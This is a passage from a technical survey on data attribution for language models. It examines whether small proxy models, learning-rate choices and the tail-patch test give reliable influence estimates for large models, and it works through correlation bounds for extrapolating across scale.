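Training the proxies to imitate the target's outputs made them behave more like the target but barely changed the LDS. Someone who can query a commercial model but doesn't know its architecture therefore cannot rely on imitation to get useful scores.

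Training settings can also change the conclusion drawn from a proxy. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared 23 ways of preparing training data and found that slightly changing a small model's learning rate could reverse which of two methods looked better. Lowering the learning rate at least thirtyfold raised the rank correlation between the small model's results and those of a tuned billion-parameter model to above 0.95.

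Their explanation is that, at a very low learning rate, the change in loss depends almost entirely on how well the gradients of the training and test data align, and this ordering is stable across model sizes. But in the same one-step approximation, the change in loss is proportional to the learning rate, so lowering the rate enough to make the rankings agree also makes the proxy's effects much too small to use as estimates for the large model.

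Other results are mixed. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) reports that results from smaller models are noisier and occasionally point in the wrong direction. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) used influence rankings from a one-billion-parameter model to choose which examples to rewrite in the training data of three other models. The effect was sometimes weaker and sometimes stronger than with each model's own ranking.

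### The tail-patch test

The tail-patch test needs no retraining. Researchers take the training examples that an attribution method scores highest for a query, train the finished model on them for one more gradient step, and measure how much the probability of the query's target text rises. A larger rise suggests that the method found examples that matter.

*LoRIF* uses the tail-patch test on language models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. On the larger model, its new method, also called LoRIF, scored 0.39%, compared with 0.18% for an earlier method, LoGRA. To justify the test, the paper plots tail-patch scores against the LDS for many methods and settings on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and finds a strong linear relationship. The main exception is a method based on the similarity of the model's internal representations.

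This supports using the test to choose between gradient-based methods. The test gives no bound on missed influence, because it uses only the examples that a method ranks highest, which were 8 of 2.2 million per query on the 7-billion-parameter model. An important example that the method scored near zero would not affect the result. The size of the result also depends on the learning rate and the number of examples, which Li and colleagues tuned by hand for each model.

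The test also substitutes an extra training step on some examples for training without them from the start. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, warn that such substitutes can measure the wrong effect. Their example is fine-tuning, which tends to overstate how much private data a model leaks after ordinary pretraining, where it sees most examples once and often forgets them.

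Direct comparisons with retraining are scarce. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) checked the tail-patch score against full retraining on only four test samples. Li and colleagues removed the 128 highest-scoring examples for each of ten queries and retrained GPT-2. Perplexity rose by 0.87 when LoRIF's examples were removed and by 0.90 when LoGRA's were. This difference is too small to separate the methods, so LoRIF's higher LDS (0.34 against 0.31) did not give it a clear advantage at finding the few most influential examples.

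### From a small model to a large one

Suppose two attribution methods have Pearson correlations of 0.6 and 0.4 with a small model's expected outputs, which have a standard deviation of 1. After calibration, their typical residuals are 0.80 and 0.92. On a large model, the correlations might be 0.3 and 0.2, and the standard deviation 3. The methods rank in the same order, but their residuals are now 2.86 and 2.94. The ranking would also be the same if the large model's outputs had a standard deviation of 0.1, but both residuals would then be below 0.1.

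The relationship between tail-patch scores and the LDS on GPT-2 has the same limitation. Converting a large model's tail-patch score into an LDS would require the line relating the two for that model. Converting that LDS into a residual would also require the model's seed noise and the spread of its outputs.

A limit on the explained share is possible if one knows how closely the two models' outputs move together across random subsets. Let r be the correlation between the additive predictions and the small model's expected outputs, and let c be the correlation between the expected outputs of the two models. The correlation between the predictions and the large model's outputs must then lie between

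rc − √((1 − r²)(1 − c²)) and rc + √((1 − r²)(1 − c²)).

| Predictions and small model, r | Small and large model, c | Explained share for the large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5% to 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.995 | 17% to 34% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 38% to 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 73% to 88% |

With r = 0.5, roughly the level of many current methods, even a correlation of 0.9 between the models guarantees almost nothing. The squared correlations of up to 0.99 that Khaddaj and colleagues found would give much tighter limits, but they apply to ten different data sources, not random subsets of one. Measuring c on random subsets requires retraining the large model.

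König and colleagues make the general point that experiments on proxies alone cannot show whether their results hold at a larger scale. Researchers could get more useful evidence by retraining models of several sizes on the same random subsets, with repeated seeds, and recording the residual, the spread of outputs and the calibration slope at each size. They could then predict the residual at the next size up and train enough models there to test the prediction. A series of successful predictions would support extrapolating one step further, if the large model has no relevant skill that the smaller ones lack. Lee and colleagues found the largest residuals just as a skill first appeared, and a proxy too small to learn the skill would not reveal them.

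A few retrainings at the target size would test the extrapolation but not replace it. With five retrained models, one can say with 95% confidence only that at most 45% of random subsets have a residual above the largest observed. With no retrained models, the only limit that needs no assumption about scale is the range of the output, so a predicted probability could be wrong by as much as 1.
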